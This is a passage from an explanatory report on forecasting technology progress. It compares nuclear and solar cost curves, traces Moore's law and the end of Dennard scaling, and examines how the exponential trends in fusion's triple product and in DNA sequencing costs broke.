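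Grubler had to estimate the cost of each reactor from yearly spending totals because the official records didn't give it. When the French national auditor published more detailed figures in 2012, *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used them to argue that earlier studies had exaggerated the increase, and that costs fell as France built more reactors of the same size and type. Koomey and colleagues, including Grubler, reject the auditor's figures, which they say leave out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs. The disagreement matters most for the first three rows of the table, where the reactors were nearly identical but their cost rose by a third in Grubler's estimates. If the auditor is right, standardization worked until France abandoned it, but if Grubler is right, even repeating a design didn't lower costs. Both sides agree that the later, larger reactors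 cost more.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that researchers were drawing general conclusions from two countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all reactors ever built. The US was an outlier. Costs rose much less in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell continuously. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three worked, notes that South Korea began with large imported reactors and has a single utility that designs, builds and runs its plants. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

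Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility, without an independent audit. They also criticized the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest and so hide one of the main costs of slow construction. Reactors have often taken longer to build as programs went on. Both objections are good, but Lovering and colleagues needed only one real exception to show that rising costs aren't inevitable, and nobody has shown that the Korean decline is false.

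In the data, costs also fell for early American reactors, from the 1950s until about 1967. Koomey and colleagues reasonably consider these plants too small and too different to reveal much about modern ones, but a forecaster in 1967 would have had data only from the early plants. Extending their cost trend would have given a confident prediction of cheap nuclear power just before costs began to climb.

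China, which has built far more reactors than any other country in the past two decades, is a second possible exception. Liu found that their overnight cost has generally fallen, though his figures come from news stories, yearbooks and environmental filings and are not audited either. He argues that costs fell mainly because cheaper Chinese equipment and labor replaced foreign equipment and labor, since cost closely follows the domestic share of a plant's contracts. He found little sign that builders were improving with practice. If he is right, the decline should end once China has replaced its imports. NEA (2020), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, also lists Russia and the United Arab Emirates among the places where construction has been more predictable.

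### Small and repeatable, or large and built on site

The most common general explanation is that solar manufacturers can learn from repetition more often and more quickly than reactor builders. France built 58 reactors in about three decades, while a typical solar factory in 2012 made more than three million modules a year. A solar manufacturer can try a new process, measure the results within a week, and copy it to every production line if it works. A reactor builder may wait ten years to find out whether an idea saved money, and the next reactor will have a different site, and perhaps different crews and rules.

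Design complexity may matter as much as size. McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik proposed a simple model in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (2011). A product has many components, and changing one also changes the cost of those connected to it. Engineers try random changes and keep only those that lower the connected group's total cost. Suppose each component costs 0.1, and a change gives it a new cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A component with no connections has a 10% chance of getting cheaper on each try. Three connected components must have a combined cost below 0.3, which has only about a 0.45% chance of happening.

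In the simplest version of the model, cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/d, where d is the number of components that change together. This has the same form as Wright's law. If the number of attempts grows in proportion to production, each doubling of production cuts cost by 50% when d is 1, by 21% when d is 3, and by 7% when d is 10. When some components have more connections than others, the most connected ones eventually limit how fast the whole product's cost falls.

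The model explains well why improvement can be slow, but it is theoretical. It reproduces the general shape of real cost curves, but it was developed without counting the connections in reactors and solar modules to see whether the numbers matched. It also can't explain why reactors got more expensive, since engineers in the model reject any change that raises cost. Real builders often have to accept such changes because a regulator or customer requires them. Complexity probably makes this worse. In the containment building, for example, a new cooling method led to a much thicker steel vessel.

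Malhotra and Schmidt, in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), sort energy technologies by how complex their design is and how much each unit has to be customized. They expect simple, standard products such as solar modules to get cheaper fastest, and complex, customized ones such as nuclear plants slowest. Sievert and colleagues tested this approach in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* by asking experts to rate technologies on these two qualities and turning the ratings into cost projections. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. That is encouraging, but wide ranges overlap easily, and the test covered three technologies whose cost histories were well known before anyone drew up the categories.

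Unit size is the explanation with the broadest statistical support. Wilson and colleagues, in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (2020), compared energy technologies of very different sizes and found that the smaller ones tended to spread and get cheaper faster. But small products also tend to be simpler and factory-made, and a correlation can't show which of these qualities is responsible. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* attributes the faster spread of small technologies partly to their lower risk and smaller investments, which have little to do with how engineers learn.

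Coal plants don't fit any of these explanations well. They are large, complicated and built on site, yet Farmer and Lafond note that they became considerably cheaper to build over much of the 20th century, until the trend reversed around 1980. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent costs from falling. A comparison within solar power fits the explanations better. Modules are made in factories and sold worldwide, while installation is local work, and the full cost of solar electricity has fallen more slowly than the price of modules. In the early 2010s, installation cost about twice as much per watt in the US as in Germany.

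Moving work into a factory doesn't guarantee savings either. The builders of Vogtle used large prefabricated sections of steel and concrete for parts of the plant, but crews still had to weld them together, run pipes and cables through them and inspect everything. Productivity at the site remained far below what industry guidelines assumed.

### Errors in both directions

Experts were too optimistic about nuclear costs and too pessimistic about solar costs. Farmer and Lafond cite a 2009 study by Mark Cooper, which found that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. In 2020, Eash-Gates and colleagues reviewed published projections and found that forecasters still assumed nuclear costs would fall by 1% to 10% with each doubling of capacity.

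Solar forecasts have instead been too pessimistic about costs, and this error has also persisted. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 paper, reports that many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. Social pressure may be one reason. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar power had already achieved one.

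Forecasters who assume that most technologies improve moderately would be expected to make both kinds of error. Solar module costs fell 23% per doubling and American reactor costs rose, but these forecasters would guess a fall of 5% or 10% for either, because that sounds reasonable for almost any technology.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested past expert forecasts for six energy technologies against simple extrapolations they made using Moore's law and Wright's law. The models' central forecasts were closer to actual 2019 costs, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. The experts were generally more confident, giving narrower ranges than the models.

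All the methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data couldn't capture. Because the six technologies respond to the same policies, they provide fewer than six independent tests. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, one of the research centers involved, quotes a similar caution about correlated technologies and a single period. The result is good evidence that experts should look at the cost record before forecasting, but weaker evidence that extrapolation is always too cautious.

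Extrapolating adoption can overshoot badly. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity by 2050. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, which is only a fraction of all energy use. The extrapolated date was therefore much too early, though solar will probably reach the agency's 16% decades before 2050.

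## Computer chips: transistor counts kept doubling while clock speeds stopped

Computer chips are the usual example of exponential progress, and Moore's law described chips before people applied it to technology in general. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds many transistors, the electrical switches that store and process data. For decades, each generation of chips had more transistors, ran faster and cost less per transistor. In the mid-2000s, clock speeds stopped rising, but manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors.

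### Moore's two forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, looked for the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Every chip needs a package, so putting more components on a chip spreads the package's cost. But a more complicated chip is also more likely to have a defect, so beyond some number the cost per component rises. In 1965 the number with the lowest cost per component was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

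Moore's forecast came true even though he had very little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes him drawing a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. He extended it about twice as far ahead as his data went back, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, most of the uncertainty was about the trend itself.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 into three causes.

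| Cause | Contribution, 1959–1975 | Moore's expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger chips | 20 times | Would continue |
| Finer lines | 32 times | Would continue |
| Better circuit and device design | About 100 times | At most another 4 times |

Together these multiply to about 64,000. Much of the design improvement had come from using space that earlier chips wasted, and by 1975 little of that space was left. Larger chips and finer lines had contributed a factor of 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the overall rate would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This was better than extending the old trend line, because he knew which part of the growth was about to run out.

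His division also shows that a chip can gain transistors without the transistors getting smaller. Burg and Ausubel studied chips made between 1959 and 2013 by Fairchild and Intel, the two chipmakers Moore helped to found, in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021). After a faster early phase, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 25 months, while the number per square millimeter took 33 months to double, because chips were also getting larger. That is annual growth of 39% in transistors per chip and 29% in transistors per square millimeter.

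### How manufacturers kept going

Manufacturers print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, a process called lithography, and finer patterns generally require shorter wavelengths. In the early 2000s they were moving to ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers (billionths of a meter) and planned to go to 157. They abandoned that plan after finding they could print finer patterns with 193-nanometer light by putting water between the lens and the silicon. Later they printed single layers in several passes, each filling gaps left by the one before. They began using extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometers, in mass production around 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had first expected.

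Chip materials and transistor designs changed too. Copper wiring began replacing aluminum in 1997. Engineers then stretched the silicon crystal to help current flow, and in 2007 Intel introduced an insulating material based on hafnium. In 2012 it began selling chips whose transistors stood up from the surface like fins, which gave better control of the current and saved space. In the newest designs, the gate, which controls the current, surrounds the current's path on all sides.

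A new generation of chips also needs new lenses, light sources and chemicals at about the same time, mostly from different companies. From the 1990s, the industry published a shared roadmap of what it would need and when. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) notes that chipmakers planned their research around Moore's law, and the Computer History Museum's *2015* calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy.

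Coordination probably explains some of the regularity, since a company that expected its rivals to double density in two years had good reason to try to match them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the early 2000s the same roadmap projected clock speeds above 10 GHz by 2010, and the industry missed that target by a wide margin.

### Why clock speeds stopped

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and one gigahertz (GHz) means a billion steps a second. Clock speeds rose about 37% a year between 1981 and 2000, from about 0.005 GHz to about 2 GHz. The fastest desktop processors can briefly reach about 6 GHz, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have brought clock speeds to more than 7,000 GHz by 2026.

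Clock speeds had been able to rise because smaller transistors switch faster and use less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter, a method now called Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

P = C · V² · f

where C is capacitance (how much charge it takes to change the voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is how often the transistor switches. Suppose engineers make every dimension 30% smaller. The capacitance falls by 30%, and the transistor can switch 43% more often. If they also cut the voltage by 30%, power per transistor falls by about half. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip produces no more heat per square millimeter than before.

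The table shows what happens if the voltage can't fall. Each figure is a multiple of its value before the shrink.

| | Lower voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, same clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacitance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Transistors per unit area | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
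| Power per unit area | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

Chips ran at 5 volts until about 1990, and over the next 15 years engineers lowered this to a little over 1 volt. Going much lower was difficult because a transistor leaks some current even when it is off. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers also have to lower the voltage at which it switches on, and each reduction of about a tenth of a volt makes the transistor leak roughly ten times as much. This ratio depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't improve it.

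The insulating layer between a transistor's control electrode and the current below it was also becoming too thin. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the limit at about seven atoms, below which a lot of current leaks through, and dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007. The hafnium insulator introduced that year could be thicker, which reduced this leak but not the other one. Voltages stayed close to 1 volt, and faster clocks would have produced more heat than manufacturers could affordably remove.

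A forecaster looking only at two decades of rising clock speeds would have had no sign that they would stop, but there was a warning in the physics. Dennard's team had pointed out in the original paper that some of the voltages in a transistor would not scale.

As the last column of the table shows, even chips with a fixed clock speed get hotter as transistors shrink. Designers coped partly by keeping some sections of the chip switched off at any given time. They also used the extra transistors to build several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice the work of one if the work divides neatly, but often it doesn't. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, two cores make it 1.8 times as fast, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast.

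The speedup from each new generation of chips therefore came to depend on the type of program. Ordinary programs gained much less than they had in the 1990s, although better designs still helped each core do more per clock step. Graphics and neural networks divide into thousands of similar calculations that can run at the same time, so they kept benefiting from additional transistors, which is partly why AI computing power could grow so quickly.

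### Chains of S-curves

Transistor counts kept growing through all these changes because new methods arrived as old ones reached their limits. Muir and colleagues describe long exponential trends as a series of overlapping S-curves. Their example is the hard drive, whose storage density roughly doubled every year for two and a half decades as manufacturers moved through five basic technologies.

In a made-up example, three technologies follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 and inflection points in years 6, 12 and 18. Each has an initial growth rate (k) of 1, and total performance is the sum of the three. The last column adds a fourth technology, with a ceiling of 10,000 and an inflection point in year 24.

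| Year | Total with three technologies | Total with a fourth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 62 | 63 |
| 18 | 610 | 634 |
| 24 | 1,108 | 6,108 |

Up to year 18, the total grows roughly tenfold every six years, close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though each technology in it follows an S-curve. In year 18, the totals with and without a fourth technology differ by only 4%, so a forecaster looking at the record could not tell whether one was coming. Six years later, the totals differ by more than a factor of five.

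Steady progress in a chain of advances is therefore weak evidence about the next advance. Extreme ultraviolet light arrived over a decade late, and transistor density might have stalled in the meantime if printing in several passes hadn't worked. When voltage stopped falling, manufacturers found no comparable substitute. To judge whether a chain will continue, a forecaster has to examine the candidates in the laboratory and find out what still prevents manufacturers from using them.

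Burg and Ausubel found six such waves in their density data. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They link the waves to particular advances, such as a new way of making the transistor's control electrode around 1971. The six-wave curve fits the data better than two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, even after a statistical penalty for its extra complexity.

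The pattern may partly result from the choice of data. Burg and Ausubel used only the densest product of each year, almost entirely from one company after the early 1970s, and a company that introduces new manufacturing processes every few years will produce a series with steps. A curve with six adjustable waves can also follow minor bumps. They projected that density would level off after one or two more waves, but they call this speculative, and six waves are not much evidence for it.

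### Faster than exponential

Over a longer period, computing improved faster than exponentially. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each measured with and without adjusting for cost. Five of the six series begin in the 19th century, and the technologies range from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to modern chips. The series include only record-setting machines, so they never go down.

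In all six cases, they could reject a constant growth rate, and doubling times had become shorter. In one of the curves they fitted, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. For instance, if the doubling time were four years in 1950 and shrank by two weeks a year, it would reach zero around 2054. Infinite performance is impossible, so a trend of this kind has to break before then.

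A curve with one constant growth rate followed by another fitted about equally well. The acceleration may therefore have been a single switch to a faster rate rather than a continuing process, perhaps when electronics replaced mechanical parts. Nagy and colleagues warn that their curves describe the past and may not predict anything. Their data came from a collection published in 2006, too early to show the effects of the end of Dennard scaling.

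### More researchers for the same doubling

A steady trend can also conceal a growing effort to maintain it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Researchers" here means research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers, not a head count. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, the productivity of each falls to an eighteenth of what it was. The 2017 working paper of the same title gives the average decline as 6.8% a year, which data on transistor density alone would not show.

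At today's productivity, the research effort of the early 1970s would take about 36 years to double transistor density, instead of two. That figure probably overstates how much progress would have slowed without the extra researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so quickly partly because the industry did so much research and used up the easier ideas. A smaller effort would have left more of those ideas unused.

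Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that this isn't surprising. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first, and 18 or 25 times the effort seems modest by comparison. This is a fair objection to the word "harder," and the working paper concedes that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Forecasters still face the same problem, because the trend needed research spending to grow by about 7% a year, and an industry can keep that up only while its sales grow too.

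Factories have also become more expensive. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb that Muir and colleagues cite. By 2026 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making the most advanced processors in volume. But rising costs or research effort are a poor guide to when a trend will end. Research effort rose for more than 40 years while density kept doubling, so anyone who took the first few years of that rise as a sign of an imminent stall would have been wrong for decades.

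### Whether Moore's law has ended

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead. Within days Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, called it alive and well, though by the end of 2023 he was describing a doubling closer to every three years. Both had a commercial interest in their claims, since Huang was defending the prices of new graphics chips and Gelsinger was trying to win customers for Intel's factories. They were also talking about different measures.

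The number of transistors in a product has kept growing at the old pace. Nvidia's largest AI processor had 54 billion transistors in 2020, and Rubin, which it announced in January 2026, has 336 billion, an average doubling time of a little over two years. But Nvidia achieved part of the increase by using more silicon. Its 2022 processor had 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and its 2024 processor had 208 billion on two, so the number per piece rose by only 30%.

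Growth in transistor density has slowed much more. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its "2-nanometer" chips in late 2025 (the name no longer refers to the size of any part). TSMC advertises that, for a typical mix of circuits, the new process fits at least 15% more transistors in a given area than the version of its 3-nanometer process that entered production about two years earlier. At 15% every two years, density would take about ten years to double. Density growth has also slowed at different times for different parts of a chip. That 3-nanometer process packed logic circuits about 60% more tightly than its predecessor, but its memory cells were no smaller.

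Cost per transistor is harder to establish because TSMC doesn't publish its prices. In the 2010s, processing a given area of silicon became about a third more expensive with each generation, but density nearly doubled, so transistors still got cheaper. With density up by only 15%, a similar price increase would make each transistor more expensive. Press reports in 2025 put the price increase for 2-nanometer silicon anywhere from 10% to more than 50%. At those prices, each transistor would cost between 4% less and at least 30% more than in the previous generation, so the long decline in cost has at best nearly stopped for the newest chips.

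Moore's 1965 article was about cost, and by that standard Huang has the better case. Moore also wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller circuits, packaged separately and then connected, as Nvidia now does.

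## Fusion and DNA sequencing: measured exponential trends that broke

Fusion and DNA sequencing both had well-measured exponential trends that later broke. Chipmakers kept transistor density growing because a new method was usually ready when the old one reached its limits. Fusion researchers had no such replacement in the 1990s. DNA sequencing got one in the 2000s, and it lowered costs far more than anyone extrapolating from past costs would have expected.

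### What the triple product measures

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, most easily those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma constantly loses heat, and a power plant has to get much more energy from fusion than it uses to keep the plasma hot.

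The triple product is the plasma's density (n) times its temperature (T) times its energy confinement time (τ), which is the heat it contains divided by the rate at which heat escapes. Doubling the density quadruples the number of collisions, so fusion power grows with n². Between roughly 10 and 20 keV (one keV is about 12 million degrees), it also grows with about T². Heat escapes in proportion to nT/τ. Therefore

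fusion power / heat loss ∝ n²T² / (nT/τ) = nTτ

Researchers ultimately want gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or target. A gain of 1 is breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, estimate that a practical power plant would need a gain of about 20 if it holds the plasma with magnets and 100 if it compresses the fuel with lasers. They also warn that the triple product doesn't determine gain by itself. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither higher density nor longer confinement can make up for the wrong temperature.

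### Twenty-six years of growth, then thirty without a record

Most of the progress came from tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold plasma in a magnetic field. The last column compares each machine with the Soviet T-3. The other figures come from the updated tables in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

| Year | Tokamak | Temperature (keV) | Density (10¹⁹ per m³) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product (T-3 = 1) |
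| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | T-3 | 0.3 | 2.25 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 1976 | PLT | 1.5 | 5.2 | 0.04 | 160 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.5 | 150 | 0.052 | 6,000 |
| 1991 | JET | 18.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 30,500 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 43 | 6.6 | 0.28 | 39,500 |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER | 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

From 1969 to 1995, the record doubled about every 1.7 years, faster than transistor counts did. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record. The best result in the tables from a tokamak that began operating after 1995 is about 80 times lower.

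The stall is slightly smaller than the record suggests. JET, the large European tokamak in England, released a record 59 megajoules in a single experiment in 2021 and 69 in another in 2023. But its operators were testing long pulses and preparing for ITER, not trying to raise the triple product or the gain. TFTR, at Princeton, also set its record partly by running at a temperature above the useful range. JET achieved a higher gain in 1997, about 0.6, with a lower triple product.

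Laser fusion progressed very differently. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires lasers at a small metal can, producing X-rays that crush a fuel capsule inside. In 2017 its triple product was about 20 times TFTR's, but its gain was only 0.03, because less than 1% of the laser energy reaches the fuel. Gain rose from 0.07 in March 2021 to 0.69 that August, while the triple product rose by only about 14%. The fuel had become hot enough for its own fusion reactions to keep heating it. NIF passed breakeven in December 2022 and reached a gain of 4.13 in April 2025. Gain here counts only the laser energy that hits the target, and producing that light takes many times as much energy in electricity.

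Other recent records belong to narrower categories. In May 2025 the German machine Wendelstein 7-X set a triple product record for long-lasting plasmas, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research* (2025). It held that value for 43 seconds, while ITER notes that the high values at JET and Japan's JT-60U lasted only a few seconds.

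In August 2026 the company Fuse announced the highest neutron yield of any commercial fusion company, 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). NIF's best shot produced over two million times as many, judging by its energy output. The Canadian company General Fusion (2026) reported progress toward an electron temperature of 1 keV, which T-3 reached in 1969. These results don't extend the old trend, but they may be sensible steps, because companies often choose designs with weaker results so far that they expect to make cheaper power plants.

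### Why nobody built the next machine

Larger plasmas hold heat longer because the heat has farther to travel. The radius of a tokamak's ring is about 1 meter in T-3, 3 meters in JET and 6 meters in ITER, the international machine under construction in France. EUROfusion's *JET’s final fusion campaigns set a new energy record* describes how researchers extrapolate from medium-sized tokamaks to JET and then to ITER. Each step up in size cost more and took longer, so researchers had fewer chances to learn, as with nuclear reactors.

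But Alcator C, built at MIT, was smaller than T-3 and had 6,000 times its triple product, because its strong magnets could hold a much denser plasma. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is trying the same approach with SPARC. Its ring has a radius of under 2 meters, and its magnets use superconductors that weren't available in suitable form in the 1990s. SPARC's projected triple product is more than 80% of ITER's, and Wurzel and Hsu's update lists it for 2027, twelve years before ITER. If SPARC performs as projected, it will show that earlier machines had to be large because their magnets were too weak.

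Funding also contributed. The US Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third for 1996, and TFTR closed in 1997. Governments balked at the price of ITER's first full design, commissioned one at about half the cost, and didn't sign the agreement to build it until 2006. But fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years of an industry survey covered in World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). If money was the main obstacle, the tokamak record should fall soon after the machines this money pays for start running. Better magnets would have the same effect, however, so a new record wouldn't show that money was the main obstacle.

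The evidence that physics was the obstacle is stronger for lasers than for tokamaks. NIF missed its original goal of ignition by 2012. Between 2017 and 2025, its gain rose more than a hundredfold with only about a quarter more laser energy, mainly because researchers improved the targets and the way they used the laser rather than building a larger machine. Tokamak researchers haven't met a comparable obstacle, because nobody has yet run a machine of the next size. The gap in tokamak progress most likely arose because the next machine, with 1990s magnets, had to be so large that no single government would pay for it, and negotiations among many governments added decades.

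### The cost of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, collected costs from the sequencing centers it funded between 2001 and 2022. The figures include labor, chemicals, overhead and the price of the machines spread over three years, but not the later analysis of the data. Most are calculated, because for years the centers were mainly sequencing other things. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain the method:

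cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

Bases are the letters of DNA, and a human genome has about 3 billion of them. Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. Machines that read shorter fragments need more coverage to produce a usable genome.

Until October 2007, the data come from Sanger sequencing, in which machines sort DNA fragments by length in thin tubes. In January 2008 NHGRI switched to second-generation machines, which read millions of fragments at once. The size of the resulting break depends on the measure. The raw cost per million bases fell by a factor of 26, from $397 in October 2007 to $15 in April 2008. The cost per genome fell only about fivefold, from $7.1 million to $1.35 million, because the newer machines' reads were shorter and NHGRI therefore raised the coverage (the average number of times each base is read) from 6 to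 30.

The rates below use the per-genome costs from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* and the centers' cumulative output from Wetterstrand and LoTempio.

| Period | Cost per genome | Yearly fall | Fall per doubling of cumulative output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sept. 2001 – Oct. 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 40% |
| Oct. 2007 – Oct. 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% | 50% |
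| Oct. 2011 – Apr. 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 16% | 27% |
| Apr. 2015 – July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | 68% in three months | – |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 13% | 28% |

The last row combines a flat stretch with a decline. Sequencing a genome still cost $1,392 in November 2018. The cost fell to around $600 within six months, then fluctuated. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so real costs fell slightly faster.

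NHGRI's data stop in May 2022. Since then, the available figures have come mostly from sellers. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, put the price of sequencing a genome at $1,000 in 2015 and about $200 in August 2025, a fall of 15% a year. Its rival Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. These prices probably leave out much of the labor and overhead that NHGRI counted. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve will replace the old one, because some newer machines read much longer fragments, which cost more but reveal more about a genome.

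### Extrapolating across the breaks

By October 2007, the natural logarithm of the sequencing cost had fallen steadily by 2.59 over 6.08 years, or 0.426 a year. A forecaster who extended that rate for four more years would have multiplied the cost by e^(−1.70), or 0.18, and predicted $1.3 million for October 2011. The actual cost was $7,743, so the forecast would have been 168 times too high.

Allowing for random shocks wouldn't have helped much. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between speed of improvement and volatility suggests a volatility, K, of about 0.34 for a technology improving this quickly. With that value, the forecast still misses by four to six standard deviations, depending on the correction for shocks that carry over from one period to the next. Their model covers ordinary variation around a trend but not the arrival of a different technology.

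A forecaster in October 2011 could have made the opposite mistake.

| Forecast made | Trend used | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct. 2007 | Since 2001 | Oct. 2011 | $1.3 million | $7,743 | 168 times too high |
| Oct. 2007 | Since 2001 | May 2022 | $14,400 | $525 | 27 times too high |
| Oct. 2011 | Since 2007 | Apr. 2015 | $20 | $4,211 | 210 times too low |
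| Oct. 2011 | Since 2001 | Apr. 2015 | $295 | $4,211 | 14 times too low |

The 2011 forecaster would have been off by a factor of 14 instead of 210 if they had used the whole record. The 2007 forecast was also more accurate after 15 years than after four, because the slow years offset part of the sudden fall.

A forecaster who extended fusion's 1969–1995 trend would have expected a tokamak to reach ITER's planned triple product in about 2000, almost four decades before the date now planned for ITER. By 2025, the trend line would have been about 200,000 times the actual tokamak record. A power plant would never need such a plasma, so the figure has little practical meaning, but it shows how quickly an error grows when a fast trend stops.

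### Why sequencing costs stopped plunging

The cost plunged because one technology replaced another, which can only happen once. After that, manufacturers had to improve the new machines to lower it further, and expenses such as labor and overhead probably made up a growing share of the total.

Illumina's dominance is another possible cause. Its machines quickly took over production at the NHGRI centers, which stopped reporting on two rival systems at the start of 2013. *Séquençage d’ADN, la fin d’un quasi-monopole* (2023), a column in a French medical journal, describes a decade of steadily falling costs with little competition. Illumina still had about 80% of the market in 2022, according to Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022). It introduced cheaper machines that year, which the geneticist Jay Shendure called "Illumina's response to the competition."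 *Séquençage de l’ADN* (2025) reports a new challenge from Roche.

High prices alone can't account for most of the slowdown. Illumina's gross margin in the 2010s was around two thirds, so selling everything at production cost would have made sequencing at most about three times cheaper. In April 2015 that would have meant a genome for $1,400, still 70 times the $20 implied by the fast trend. Weak competition may have done more harm by giving Illumina less reason to hurry. But Illumina was already dominant in 2015, when its new machines caused the sudden drop in cost. The machines' chemistry was largely unchanged, and the savings came from running many of them in parallel.

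Wright's law seems to offer a further explanation, but at least within NHGRI's program, falling costs drove production more than production lowered costs. The fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output varies much less than the yearly rate. The centers' cumulative output doubled nearly ten times between October 2007 and October 2011, but only twice in the next three and a half years. However, NHGRI's sequencing budget shrank from about $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, so the centers produced more because sequencing had become cheaper.

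### Signs before the breaks

Growth in fusion's record triple product slowed from 79% a year between 1969 and 1984 to 26% between 1984 and 1991, then to 8% between 1991 and 1995. Extending the 1969–1984 trend to 1991 would have given a figure 11 times too high.

One source of growth, rising temperature, had also run out. Temperature rose 62-fold between T-3 and JET's 1991 record, which accounts for about 40% of the increase in the triple product on a log scale. By then the plasma was in the useful range of roughly 10 to 30 keV, so the remaining twelvefold increase to ITER's level had to come from density and confinement time. Moore had noticed in 1975 that a source of growth in chip design had similarly run out, and lowered his forecast.

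The clearest sign that the fusion trend would break was that nobody was building a successor to the large tokamaks. TFTR, JET and JT-60 (later upgraded to JT-60U) all began operating between 1982 and 1985, and in 1995 ITER was still a design. A machine of that size takes a decade or more to build, so even a forecaster who knew no plasma physics could have ruled out a large tokamak reaching ITER's level of performance by 2000.

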